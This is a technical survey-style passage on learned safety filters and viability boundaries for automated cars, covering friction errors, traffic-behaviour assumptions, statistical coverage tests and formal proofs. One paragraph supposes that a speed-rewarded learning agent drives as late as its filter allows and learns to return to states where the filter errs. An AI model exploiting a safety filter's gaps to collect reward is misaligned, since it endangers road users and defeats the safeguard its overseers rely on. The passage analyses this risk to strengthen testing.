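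For a stationary vehicle ahead, the learned boundary was close to $d=0.072v^2+0.253v+5.3$. At a gap of 30 m, this boundary allows a speed of about 17 m/s, while the stopping-distance formula with a deceleration of 8 m/s² allows 20 m/s. Shojaei and Palle attribute the difference to the controller's horizon, time step and cost settings. If that is right, the classifier has learned the limits of this controller, and a better driver might avoid some of the crashes it classifies as unavoidable.

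When they then added a 0.2 s reaction delay, brake lag, air drag, rolling resistance and a slope, the permitted speed at 30 m fell to about 14 m/s. They consider the delay the main cause, but it uses up less than 3 m at that speed. Drag, rolling resistance and the slope, which runs uphill in their equations, all help the car slow down, so they can't explain the drop. The brake lag accounts for some of the rest, but part of the drop remains unexplained. The thesis claims a large saving in simulations without giving the number of runs or the classifier's accuracy, so the evidence for efficiency is much weaker than in the VBOC comparison.

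### When the simulated tyres grip too well

Every method so far finds the point of no return for the simulated car, which may differ from the real car's. Suppose the simulator assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the real tyres allow only 4 m/s². Tyres can slow a car by at most $\mu g$, the coefficient of friction times the acceleration due to gravity, so these decelerations correspond to $\mu\approx0.82$ and $\mu\approx0.41$. The slippery surface in the emergency-avoidance tests by Jiang and colleagues had even less friction, with $\mu\approx0.3$.

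Stopping from 20 m/s now takes 50 m instead of 25 m. The simulator labels every gap between 25 and 50 m viable, and every one of those labels is a false-safe error. A filter that waits until the learned boundary and then brakes fully hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times4\times25}=\sqrt{200}\approx14\ \text{m/s}.$$

The same holds at other speeds. The false-safe strip is 6 m deep at 10 m/s and 56 m deep at 30 m/s, and the car always hits at 71 per cent of its original speed.

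More samples would only make the network reproduce the wrong boundary more precisely. Sampling near the boundary doesn't help, because a random shift of 10 cm is tiny compared with an error of 25 m. Testing against fresh simulator data wouldn't reveal the problem either. The reference network of Dallas and colleagues and the test states for VBOC come from the same equations as the training data, so they measure how well a network has learned the model, not whether the model is right. Shojaei and Palle also warn that errors in the controller that supplies the labels can pass into the learned boundary.

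Training with the lowest plausible grip removes the false-safe errors, but on a dry road the filter would then start braking at 50 m when 25 m is enough. To avoid this, the network could take the available deceleration $b$ as another input and learn $d=v^2/(2b)$ for a range of surfaces, though the car would then have to estimate its grip while driving. Dallas and colleagues add a constant to the state in this way to adjust how early their filter intervenes, but they do not do it for friction. An error in the assumed grip is easy to detect, since one hard stop on an empty road would show that the car slows at 4 m/s² instead of 8.

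### Learning from recordings alone

Recordings of real driving reflect real friction, and sometimes they are the only data a designer has. But a filter trained on them changes how the car drives, which takes it into states the recordings don't contain. The usual remedy is to drive with the new filter, label the new states and retrain. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that these extra runs can be expensive and, with a half-trained filter, unsafe.

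They instead train the filter to distrust unfamiliar states. Their safety function $B$ is a neural network that should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For each recorded safe state $x$, the program tries a set $V_x$ of random actions in a learned model of the dynamics and predicts the next state $x'_v$ for each action $v$. It then adds the following quantity, averaged over the recorded safe states and multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training loss:

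$$\tau\ln\sum_{v\in V_x}\exp\!\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big).$$

For small $\tau$, this term is close to the highest safety score among the predicted states, so minimising it lowers any high score that the data don't support. The other parts of the loss keep the scores of recorded safe states positive.

Like the classifier that Kalisiak and van de Panne trained on surviving vehicles, the filter may reject viable states that are missing from its data. It also depends on a learned model, which may be wrong for actions that no driver took.

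In one test, a simulated robot had to steer round an obstacle using overhead camera images. Two controllers that imitated the recorded behaviour collided in 36 and 22 per cent of runs without a filter. With an ordinary learned filter they collided in 6 and 16 per cent of runs, and with the conservative filter neither collided in its 50 runs. The robot also reached its goal more often with the conservative filter than with the ordinary one.

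In a swimming task with a speed limit, the ordinary filter raised the average cost of violations across five controllers from 1.49 to 2.34. The conservative filter reduced it to 0.59, with little loss of reward. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the ordinary filter did badly because it took the swimmer far from the training data. In a hopping task, the cost fell from 0.74 without a filter to 0.39 with the ordinary filter and 0.31 with the conservative one.

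These results support distrusting unfamiliar states, but they provide little evidence about finding a point of no return. The training data must already have safe and unsafe labels, and in the navigation tasks only contact with the obstacle counts as unsafe. In those tasks, the robot sets its velocity directly and can stop at its next decision, so, unlike a car, it is never in an unviable state before contact.

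## Traffic: whether a crash is unavoidable depends on what others may do

When the obstacle is a parked car, the moving car's speed, its brakes and the gap between them determine whether a crash is still avoidable. In traffic, the same gap can be enough to avoid a crash or too small, depending on what nearby drivers might do.

### How hard the car in front may brake

Two cars drive at 20 m/s in the same lane. The follower reacts 0.5 s after the leader starts to brake, then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 10 m before it reacts and 33.3 m while braking, or 43.3 m in all. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, so the follower needs a gap of about 18.3 m.

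If the leader never brakes harder than 4 m/s², it takes 50 m to stop, which is farther than the follower travels. The cars are closest after 1.5 s, when both have slowed to 14 m/s and the gap has shrunk by only 1.5 m.

| Hardest braking by the leader | Gap the follower needs | A gap of 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.5 m | viable |
| 5 m/s² | 3.8 m | viable |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m | only just too short |
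| 8 m/s² | 18.3 m | unviable |
| stops dead against an obstacle | 43.3 m | unviable |

If the gap is 10 m and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide after 2.1 s at a closing speed of about 7 m/s. Each label for that gap is correct under its own assumption about the leader, so more data about the follower's brakes won't show whether the gap is viable.

The definition of the viability kernel therefore needs another ingredient. Let $D$ be the set of behaviours that the other drivers may show, and $d_t$ what they do at step $t$. Then

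$$S_V(D)=\{\,s:\ \exists\,\pi\ \ \forall (d_t)\in D\ \ \forall t\ge 0,\ \ s_t\notin S_F\,\},\qquad s_{t+1}=T(s_t,\pi(s_t),d_t).$$

One policy must now work against every behaviour in $D$, so enlarging $D$ can only shrink the kernel.

The most cautious choice is to include everything physically possible in $D$. *DualShield* (2026), a planner for driving among human drivers, does this by computing its unsafe states against the worst manoeuvres a human-driven vehicle could make. Oh and colleagues take a similar approach, training disturbances adversarially within a fixed limit on their strength.

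On a public road, this choice can leave no viable states. Suppose two cars approach each other at 20 m/s on a road too narrow for them to pass. If both brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 50 m is enough. If the other driver may keep coming, no gap is enough, because that driver can hit a car that has already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car surrounded by other cars likewise cannot stop any of them from driving into it. They write that ruling out such situations amounts to "staying in the garage".

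### Learning what drivers do near a collision

Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, look for a smaller $D$ in recordings of human driving. They assume that sensible drivers don't get into situations where they can't avoid a collision. If that is true, the recordings show how dangerous drivers let a situation become before they brake or steer away.

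Let $b$ measure the separation between two cars, with zero at contact. Braking and steering affect its second derivative, so Leung and colleagues describe careful driving by a condition on that derivative, called a *high-order control barrier function*. In the simple version they chose for highway driving, it reads

$$\ddot b+(p_1+p_2)\,\dot b+p_1p_2\,b\ \ge\ 0.$$

Suppose a car is 15 m behind a slower one and closing at 10 m/s, and $b$ is the gap. With $p_1=p_2=1$ per second, the condition requires the closing speed to fall at 5 m/s² or more. With both equal to 2 per second, it requires no braking until the gap shrinks to 10 m. Larger values therefore describe drivers who brake later.

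Very large values would allow every recorded action and nearly every other action too. The fitting program therefore penalises slack as well as recorded actions that break the condition, so that the condition fits tightly around the data. It caps the slack penalty to stop cars that are far apart from dominating the fit. Like the viability classifier of Kalisiak and van de Panne, the method needs only safe examples, but it treats a reckless move as safe if no crash followed.

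The data came from a highway scenario in which cars weave across each other's paths. Leung and colleagues assumed that neither driver can observe the other's controls. They trained a neural network to predict a range for the other car's action and fitted the condition to the least helpful action in that range.

They then put the condition into a reachability game between the automated car and another driver. In discrete steps, the game replaces the usual worst-case rule with

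$$\min_{d\in\tilde D(s)}\ \max_{a\in A(s,d)}\ V\big(T(s,a,d)\big),$$

where $\tilde D(s)$ contains the other driver's actions that leave the automated car some way to satisfy the condition, and $A(s,d)$ contains the actions that satisfy it. The other driver may be as unhelpful as possible, but only within that limit.

The order of play matters because the condition constrains both cars' actions jointly. Suppose two oncoming cars can each brake at up to 8 m/s², and the condition requires their braking to total 10 m/s². If the automated car chose first, it could brake at 2 m/s² and count on the other driver to brake at 8 m/s². Leung and colleagues let the other driver choose first, so the automated car has to brake at 8 m/s². They prove that this order never gives a more optimistic value than the reverse.

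They computed the unsafe states over a two-second horizon for pairs of cars at 15 to 30 m/s. Under the standard worst-case game, 10.92 per cent of the grid was unsafe. The table compares this result with those under three other assumptions, as percentages of the whole grid.

| Assumption | Unsafe under both | Unsafe only in the worst case | Unsafe only under this assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned condition | 9.62 | 1.30 | 0.15 |
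| Both cars brake fully without steering | 9.40 | 1.52 | 2.52 |
| Both cars keep their velocity | 9.43 | 1.49 | 2.79 |

The learned condition removes about 12 per cent of the worst-case unsafe set, much of it at the sides. In one comparison, with the cars at 18 and 25 m/s, the worst-case set includes normal driving in the next lane, while the learned set is much narrower. The two fixed assumptions remove slightly more of the worst-case set but add many states outside it, because they don't let the automated car swerve out of danger. The learned condition can also be stricter than the worst case, because it rules out some of the automated car's actions too.

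Crash-free data can't show whether the 1.3 per cent was safe to remove. Leung and colleagues evaluated all four sets on NGSIM, recordings of traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles that contain no collisions. The lowest safety value was −0.38 for the worst-case set and −0.37 for the learned one, and the fifth percentiles were 0.24 and 0.23. The learned set was therefore hardly less cautious than the worst-case set in the tightest situations. The medians differed a little more, at 4.04 and 4.17.

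A negative value on this highway is not necessarily wrong when no crash follows, because the state may be unviable only if another driver drives badly. The two-second horizon is a weakness, though. In the car-following example, the crash from a 10 m gap comes after 2.1 s, so the calculation would miss it even if it allowed for the leader braking at 8 m/s². The researchers haven't yet tested the learned set in a car that acts on it.

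### Rules about who has to act

Traffic rules offer another way to limit $D$. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which guarantees only that the automated car is never to blame for an accident. If a neighbour swerves into a car that is keeping to its lane, the neighbour is to blame.

For two cars in one lane, the follower is responsible for keeping its distance. The original version gives both cars the same braking limit $b$, and allows for the follower accelerating at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$. Leaving out the lengths of the cars, and provided the follower stops after the leader, the required gap is

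$$d_{\min}=\rho\,v_\rho+\frac{v_\rho^2-v_f^2}{2b},\qquad v_\rho=v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}},$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. At 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, braking at 8 m/s² and acceleration of 2 m/s², this comes to about 13 m. The follower in the example can brake at only 6 m/s² and would hit a hard-braking leader from that distance, even without accelerating first.

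Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time and the limits, but it is difficult to choose values that suit every road. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which values based on average human driving were too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, instead infers the braking and acceleration limits from the recent paths of nearby vehicles. This makes RSS more like the learned approach, since its limits then also depend on how people happened to drive.

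RSS counts a situation as dangerous when the distances along and across the road are both too short (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026). Such a situation may still be viable. The RSS distances are deliberately conservative and exclude situations that a car could still escape, so *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenarios, had to replace them with distances based on physical limits.

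*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes NVIDIA's geometric way of dividing responsibility among road users. Each road user has a *safety procedure*, which for a car means braking at no less than a set rate while following the lane or its current course. A car's *claimed set* is the space it could occupy at each future moment if it braked at any rate between that minimum and the hardest possible. Each road user must start its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before its claimed set overlaps with another's.

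This prevents collisions because a claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure. If every vehicle starts the procedure in time, the sets never overlap, and the vehicles inside them never touch. In the example, 6 m/s² would be the follower's minimum braking and 8 m/s² the leader's maximum. The two claimed sets begin to overlap at a gap of 8.3 m, and the follower must add 10 m for its own reaction time, which again gives 18.3 m. The leader has no duty to help, because it could do so only by giving up its right to brake.

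For the two oncoming cars, the sets meet at a gap of 50 m, and both drivers have to act to avoid a crash. If the other driver doesn't, the automated car can be hit even if it does its part perfectly.

Nistér and colleagues claim that the Safety Force Field has an advantage in slow, dense traffic. A driver changing lanes there often has to push in diagonally before the car behind has made room. A rule that checks the two distances separately and requires at least one to be sufficient forbids this. The Safety Force Field checks the combined shapes and can allow it. It doesn't rely on last-second swerves, which might endanger a third car, so it will reject some viable states.

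Leung and colleagues modelled these designs roughly by assuming that both cars brake fully without steering. This assumption gave the highest safety values on the Los Angeles data, with a minimum of 0.13 and a median of 4.52, and they consider it the most optimistic of the four they compared. Their judgement applies to the simplified version, which omits the response time in RSS and the range of possible braking in the Safety Force Field.

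### Keeping a plan that works against every lawful move

Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, assume that other drivers obey traffic law but may otherwise do anything. They call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*. The set of dangerous positions then depends on the traffic at that moment, so their program computes it while the car drives. It works as a safety filter for a learning agent that proposes a two-second trajectory every 0.4 s:

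1. It predicts every position that each nearby vehicle could lawfully reach.
2. It finds the states at the end of the two seconds from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.
3. It finds the positions that the car itself could reach without touching any of the predicted ones.
4. It picks the trajectory closest to the agent's proposal that stays within those positions and ends in one of the safe states.

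The prediction combines three assumptions. First, a vehicle cannot exceed a maximum acceleration. Second, it does not reverse or leave its permitted lanes, and its speed stays within a limit that allows for some speeding. Third, certain vehicles must keep a safe distance from the automated car, so they cannot cut in just in front of it. If a vehicle violates the second or third assumption, the program loosens or drops that assumption for as long as the violation lasts.

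The safe end states form an *invariably safe set*, a concept that Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, introduced along with a fast way to compute an inner approximation. It corresponds to the viability kernel for traffic that behaves as predicted. Wang and Althoff keep the states in which the car has at least this gap to the vehicle ahead:

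$$\Delta=\max\Big\{\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_j^2}{2b_j}+\delta v,\ 0\Big\}.$$

Here $v$ and $b$ are the car's speed and braking limit, $v_j$ and $b_j$ are those of the vehicle ahead, and $\delta$ is the reaction time. For the hard-braking leader in the example, the formula gives a gap of 18.3 m. For the gently braking leader it gives zero, although the follower needs 1.5 m, because the formula compares only where the two cars stop. This problem doesn't arise when the braking limits are equal, and a slippery road then has much less effect on the required gap. Two cars at 20 m/s that lose the same amount of grip still need a gap of only $\delta v$.

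Every accepted plan is a *fail-safe trajectory*. If the program finds no new plan in the next cycle, the car keeps following the old one, which leads to a state where the car can brake safely behind the vehicle ahead. The car can then crash only if someone else breaks the assumptions or the model of the car is wrong.

Wang and Althoff tested this on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They cut the recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 s and in each one replaced a randomly chosen car with the automated car. They first let this car choose its actions at random, with the filter switched on.

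| How the scenario ended | Share |
|---|---|
| No safe plan from the start, along the road | 16.5% |
| No safe plan from the start, across the road | 1.1% |
| Collision caused by another vehicle | 11.5% |
| Reached the goal | 23.8% |
| Ran out of time | 47.1% |

The automated car caused no collisions at any planning horizon tested. An earlier filter by Wang used a barrier function and assumed that vehicles ahead would brake as hard as they could in their own lanes. That filter caused more accidents as the horizon grew, and it could not handle a vehicle changing lanes.

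They then removed the scenarios without a safe plan along the road and trained a learning agent on part of the remaining 2,352. With the filter, the agent never caused a collision or left the road during training. It also learned much faster than an agent without the filter, which crashed or left the road almost every time for the first third of its training.

Many of the collisions caused by others are probably due to the test. If the recorded vehicles follow their original paths, they cannot brake for a car that slows down at random in front of them. A clearer problem is that the filter took 473 ms on average, longer than the 400 ms between plans. Wang and Althoff expect to shorten this time by removing the Python parts of their prototype.

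*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) applied legal safety to critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner proposing them ignored other road users.

### When a driver breaks the assumption

The 16.5 per cent of scenarios with no safe plan began from the positions of real cars with human drivers. Some may have been rejected because the program uses approximations and doesn't consider swerving into the next lane, but many of these drivers were probably following too closely. An automated car that kept its distance would rarely put itself in such a state, though another driver could do so by cutting in. Assuming the physical worst case would leave more scenarios without a safe plan. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous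 Vehicles*, note that in dense traffic this assumption can leave a planner with no feasible motion.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by learning each driver's habits during the drive. Their program draws an ellipse around the accelerations it has recorded for a vehicle, then predicts where the vehicle could go if it used any acceleration inside the ellipse. When the vehicle's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the program widens it.

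This method adapts well to a driver who gradually becomes more aggressive, but it can adapt too late to one who brakes hard without warning. Suppose the leader in the example has never braked harder than 4 m/s², and the automated car follows at 10 m. The first time the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the program detects that the gap was too short just as the crash becomes unavoidable. Yang and colleagues point out that including the worst case in the ellipse from the start restores the stronger guarantee. But their update can only enlarge the ellipse, so the car would then stay as cautious as a worst-case planner for the whole drive.

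Estimating the probability of a crash still requires assumptions about other drivers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained a car to turn at junctions without signs, and blocked any action whose predicted path came too close to another vehicle's. The car learned without a collision in simulation, but the researchers assumed that other drivers' behavior follows a known distribution and that those drivers try to protect themselves.

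In the worked example, the safety margin is 15 m, random errors have a standard deviation of 3 m, and the other driver moves 8 m away from the danger. The formula then gives an upper limit of about 0.9 per cent on the chance of that vehicle breaching the margin. The limit rises to 2 per cent if the driver does nothing to help, and to 9 per cent if the driver moves 8 m the wrong way.

Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurances of their learned condition no longer hold if a driver breaks it. They suggest adding a detector for unusual behaviour, which would help only if it raised the alarm while the car could still avoid a crash. For a follower that is already too close, any alarm may come too late.

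It therefore matters how long a manoeuvre depends on others behaving well. A car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane road can at first drop back, and near the end it is certain to get in ahead. In between, it may need the oncoming driver not to speed up. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* uses invariably safe sets to mark the two ends of this stretch, a "point of no return" and a "point of guaranteed arrival". Before the manoeuvre begins, it adjusts the plan to make the distance between them as short as possible.

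## Testing and proving coverage of a learned set

Most experiments so far have looked for false-safe errors by running a vehicle and counting failures, often in a few dozen runs. The four-legged robot, for example, completed 50 trials safely, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. A car that uses its safety filter ten times a second requires evidence about much rarer errors, or a reason to believe there are none.

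### How many safe runs are enough

Suppose a tester draws $N$ starting states at random from the learned set, simulates the fallback policy from each one, and sees no failure. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the set leads to failure, each run survives with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $N$ survive with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The tester can therefore claim with confidence $1-\beta$ that the share is at most $\varepsilon$ once

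$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table gives the number of failure-free runs this takes.

| Largest failure share | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | $\beta=10^{-16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 690 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 | 370,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 37 million |

Extra confidence takes few extra runs because $\beta$ enters through its logarithm, but a failure share ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

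*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies this kind of test to value functions learned with DeepReach. The bound covers every state from which the learned policy fails, which are the relevant states for a filter that will hand control to that policy.

If some runs fail, the designer can shrink the set by accepting only states whose learned value exceeds a threshold. To exclude every failure, the threshold must be at least the highest learned value of any failing state, so a single failing state can force the set to exclude many safe ones. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a braking car's value function accept gaps up to 6.7 m too short at 30 m/s, so the threshold must be 6.7 m. At 10 m/s the error is only 0.3 m, but with the same threshold the filter requires a gap of 12.7 m when 6.3 m is enough.

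Lin and Bansal instead allow the tester to keep a set with some failures in exchange for a weaker guarantee. With $k$ failures in $N$ runs, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta,$$

which reduces to the earlier one when $k=0$. The method belongs to *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample, and lets the user discard some of the sampled cases at a known price.

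Their main example has three simulated cars that move at constant speed and can only steer. Each car has a position and a heading, so there are nine state variables, too many for a grid. They ran 3,684,118 tests, the number needed to guarantee a safe share of 99.999 per cent with $\beta=10^{-16}$ if none fails. The largest set without a failure had a volume of 0.56. Allowing 731 failures raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed safe share only to 99.974 per cent.

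They also retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, weighting cautious errors a thousandth as much as optimistic ones. For a guaranteed share of 99.99 per cent, retraining raised the volume only from 0.782 to 0.80 for the three cars. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, it raised the volume from zero to 0.19.

*Conformal prediction*, a technique from machine learning, gives the same numbers by ranking the test runs by how close each came to failure. A new state from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking, so it survives with probability at least $(N-k)/(N+1)$. This probability is an average over all the test samples the tester might have drawn. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) contrasts such averages with guarantees that hold, at a stated confidence, for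 the set actually obtained. Lin and Bansal use conformal prediction to derive a guarantee for the actual set, and get exactly the inequality above.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) also finds that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation produce identical sets, but interprets their guarantees differently. Conformal prediction bounds the chance that a new observation will fall outside the estimate, whereas scenario optimisation bounds the error of a set already learned. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to tune a safety filter, calibrating when a learned safe policy should take over from the nominal controller.

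All these calculations assume that the test states played no part in choosing the set. If a designer retrains after every failed test and then tests again, each new test is another chance for a bad set to pass by luck. Ten attempts at $\beta=0.001$ raise the risk of such a pass to as much as 1 per cent, even if each attempt uses fresh states. At $\beta=10^{-16}$, the risk stays very small even after a great many attempts.

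### When the failures lie in one corner

The tester's bound is an average over the test distribution, so it does not show where the failing states are. In nine dimensions, a faulty region that spans a quarter of the range of every variable fills only $4^{-9}$ of a box-shaped state space, or about four millionths. A test with 69,000 random states would miss this region 77 per cent of the time. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to guarantees about the states a system can reach, in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. An estimate of those states can omit a thin region far from everything it includes and still satisfy a bound on the probability it misses.

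Failures can be more common on the road than in a test that samples states evenly, because a controller visits some states more often than others. A careful driver who brakes at 3 m/s² might never encounter a false-safe error near the boundary, but an agent rewarded for speed would brake as late as its filter allows and encounter such errors often. Suppose this agent spends half its time in a strip along the boundary that contains 1 per cent of the test states. If all the failing states lie in this strip and the agent spreads its visits evenly over it, a failure share of 1 in 10,000 among the test states becomes 1 in 200 among the states the agent visits. At ten decisions a second, the agent would enter a failing state every 20 seconds on average. A learning agent could enter failing states even more often, because it might find higher rewards there and learn to return.

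If the tester knows how much more often each state will come up in use than in the test, weighted conformal prediction can correct for the difference. But nobody knows these ratios in advance for a controller that is still learning. The tester could instead draw the states from actual drives with the filter on. But successive states in one drive are almost identical, so $N$ would have to count separate drives, and a new controller would need a new test.

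### Filling the space between tests

To rule out a faulty region altogether, the tester needs a limit on how quickly the safety value can change from one state to the next. If the value changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then a test at $s_i$ also limits the value at every nearby state $s$:

$$V(s)\ge V(s_i)-K\lVert s-s_i\rVert.$$

The learned set contains no false-safe errors if every state in it lies within a distance $r$ of a tested state whose value exceeds $Kr$. The tester has to record the margin by which each run avoided a crash, because knowing only that it did so does not establish that neighbouring states are safe.

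The braking car's value, $d-v^2/16$, changes by 1 m per metre of gap and, at speeds up to 30 m/s, by at most 3.75 m per m/s of speed. If tests are spaced 1 m and 1 m/s apart, every state is within half a spacing of a test in each direction, so its value differs from the tested one by at most $0.5+0.5\times3.75\approx2.4$ m. Covering gaps up to 100 m takes 3,000 runs with full braking. If the car stops more than 2.4 m short of the obstacle, the run proves that every state within half a spacing of its starting point is viable too. This is a much stronger result than 69,000 random tests could give, but it leaves a band near the boundary undecided. Spacing the tests ten times more closely in each direction reduces the margin to 24 cm but takes 300,000 runs.

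The limit $K$ has to come from knowledge of the system. Samples alone cannot rule out a sudden jump between two of them, so a limit estimated from samples can miss such a jump. For a learned fallback policy, there may be no finite limit. If the policy passes an obstacle on the left from one state and on the right from a neighboring state, the remaining clearance can change abruptly.

Even with smooth dynamics, neighbouring runs drift apart, and small gaps between starting states become large ones later. Liu and colleagues analyse this for a related problem, in which someone samples starting states to map where a system can be after a time $T$. Let $L$ limit how quickly neighbouring states can separate, so that a distance grows by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$. If the starting set has no thin spikes and every part of it has a fair chance of being sampled, mapping the result to within a distance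 $r$ in $n$ dimensions takes a number of samples that grows as

$$\left(\frac{e^{LT}}{r}\right)^{n}.$$

They prove that this many samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method based on independent samples can do better in the worst case. With $L=1$ per second and $T=2.5$ s, the time the car takes to stop from 20 m/s, the factor $e^{nLT}$ is about 150 in two dimensions and 3.3 million in six. This is in addition to the growth with dimension that already limits grids.

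Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on simulated robot arms. Their fitted trends imply that halving the error took about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. When they chose starting states adversarially to find poorly covered areas, the factors fell to about 7 and 23. Choosing tests this way clearly helped, but it was also less effective with eight variables than with four.

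### Treating the unknown as unsafe

A designer can also distrust every state that the data do not cover. Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, does this with a model made of seven neural networks that each predict the next state. Their predictions agree where training data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. Dyna-SAuR counts a state-action pair as certain if the uncertainty from this disagreement is below a threshold.

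The filter then trains inside the model. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the simulated system has not failed and the model is certain, and the same penalty of 100 whether the system fails or the model becomes uncertain. A further term discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary.

Once the filter is ready, a control policy acts in the real environment for 40,000 steps under the filter's supervision. The program adds the new data to the model, trains a new filter and repeats the cycle. As the region where the model is certain grows, the filter permits more actions.

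For the braking car, suppose the first recordings contain no braking harder than 3 m/s². A filter restricted to what those recordings cover would require a gap of 67 m at 20 m/s. Once the data include braking at 4 m/s², the filter could allow 50 m, and with data on full braking it could allow 25 m. Each extension requires the car to try something slightly beyond what it has done before, so the uncertainty threshold must be loose enough to permit this.

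Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated non-driving tasks. In a version of CartPole, a cart must carry a balanced pole quickly to a goal near the end of its track. None of the ten training runs had more than one failure. In Walker, a two-legged figure with 17 state variables must keep its body within a range of heights and angles. Once it has jumped too high, no action in the air can prevent the violation, so here too the mistake comes before the failure. On both tasks, their method had at most a hundredth as many failures during training as any of the three methods they compared it with, one of which had no safety mechanism.

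These counts exclude an initial phase of data collection without safety constraints. This phase took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, with every other action chosen at random. At ten decisions a second, 4 million steps would be 111 hours of driving. Nobody could collect such data on a public road, but recordings from another source could replace it if they covered the actions well enough.

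The method also depends on where the practice runs start. In CartPole, many of the simulated runs start from states 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure, where the filter can probably still prevent it. The crash predictors use a similar danger window to label states, but here the program uses it to choose where to practise. Failures increased when the researchers started every run from the task's ordinary starting states instead.

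To check whether the model's confidence was justified, they compared predictions from the first five models of one CartPole run with the true next states. Every prediction classed as certain had an error below 0.01, and predictions were also accurate well outside the certain region. This is good evidence that the threshold was cautious for this system, but errors can still add up over many steps. The program stops training a filter when its simulated runs stop getting longer. This is a practical rule and does not guarantee that the permitted set is free of false-safe errors.

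### A proof for highway driving

A proof can cover every state in a set, including ones nobody sampled. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove that a car controlled by a neural network never hits another car in its lane, provided the controller takes only actions that satisfy a certain formula. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. It is designed for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

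Their model contains the automated car and one other car, which may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The automated car's controller runs at least once every $T$ seconds. Its brakes may vary in strength but always achieve at least a deceleration $b$, while the other car brakes at up to $b_j$. With the other car in front, the automated car at speed $v$ can still avoid a collision if the gap $d$ between the bumpers satisfies

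$$d>\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_j^2}{2b_j}.$$

An acceleration $a$ that the car may have to hold until the next decision needs additional room. If the car would still be moving at the end of the cycle, the condition for any choice gentler than the guaranteed braking is

$$d>\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_j^2}{2b_j}+\Big(\frac{a}{b}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{aT^2}{2}+vT\Big).$$

For the two cars at 20 m/s, with braking limits of 6 and 8 m/s² and half a second between decisions, full braking is acceptable at any gap above 8.3 m. Coasting needs a gap of 18.3 m, as in the traffic example, and accelerating at 2 m/s² needs 22 m. At a gap of 20 m, the controller may therefore coast but not accelerate at that rate.

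The proof works by induction. As in the viable set, every permitted action leads to a state that offers another permitted action, but here a formula replaces the learned labels. Prebet and colleagues prove this for all values of the limits at once. They assume that the other car can brake at least as hard as the automated car's guaranteed minimum braking, which rules out collisions between cars whose stopping points are far enough apart.

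When the other car is behind, the fallback action is to accelerate away. The proof treats the two cases separately, so it doesn't cover a car with one vehicle close in front and another close behind, where the two fallbacks conflict. It also doesn't cover lane changes, bends, or errors in the measured positions and speeds. A car in front that hits an obstacle and stops faster than its brakes allow would also violate the proof's assumptions.

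### Networks that passed their tests

Prebet and colleagues use the formula as a safety filter that overrides the network's output or restricts the network to permitted actions. They also use it with a program called NCubeV, which can search the network's entire input space for viable states in which the network outputs a forbidden action. If there are none, the network can drive without a filter.

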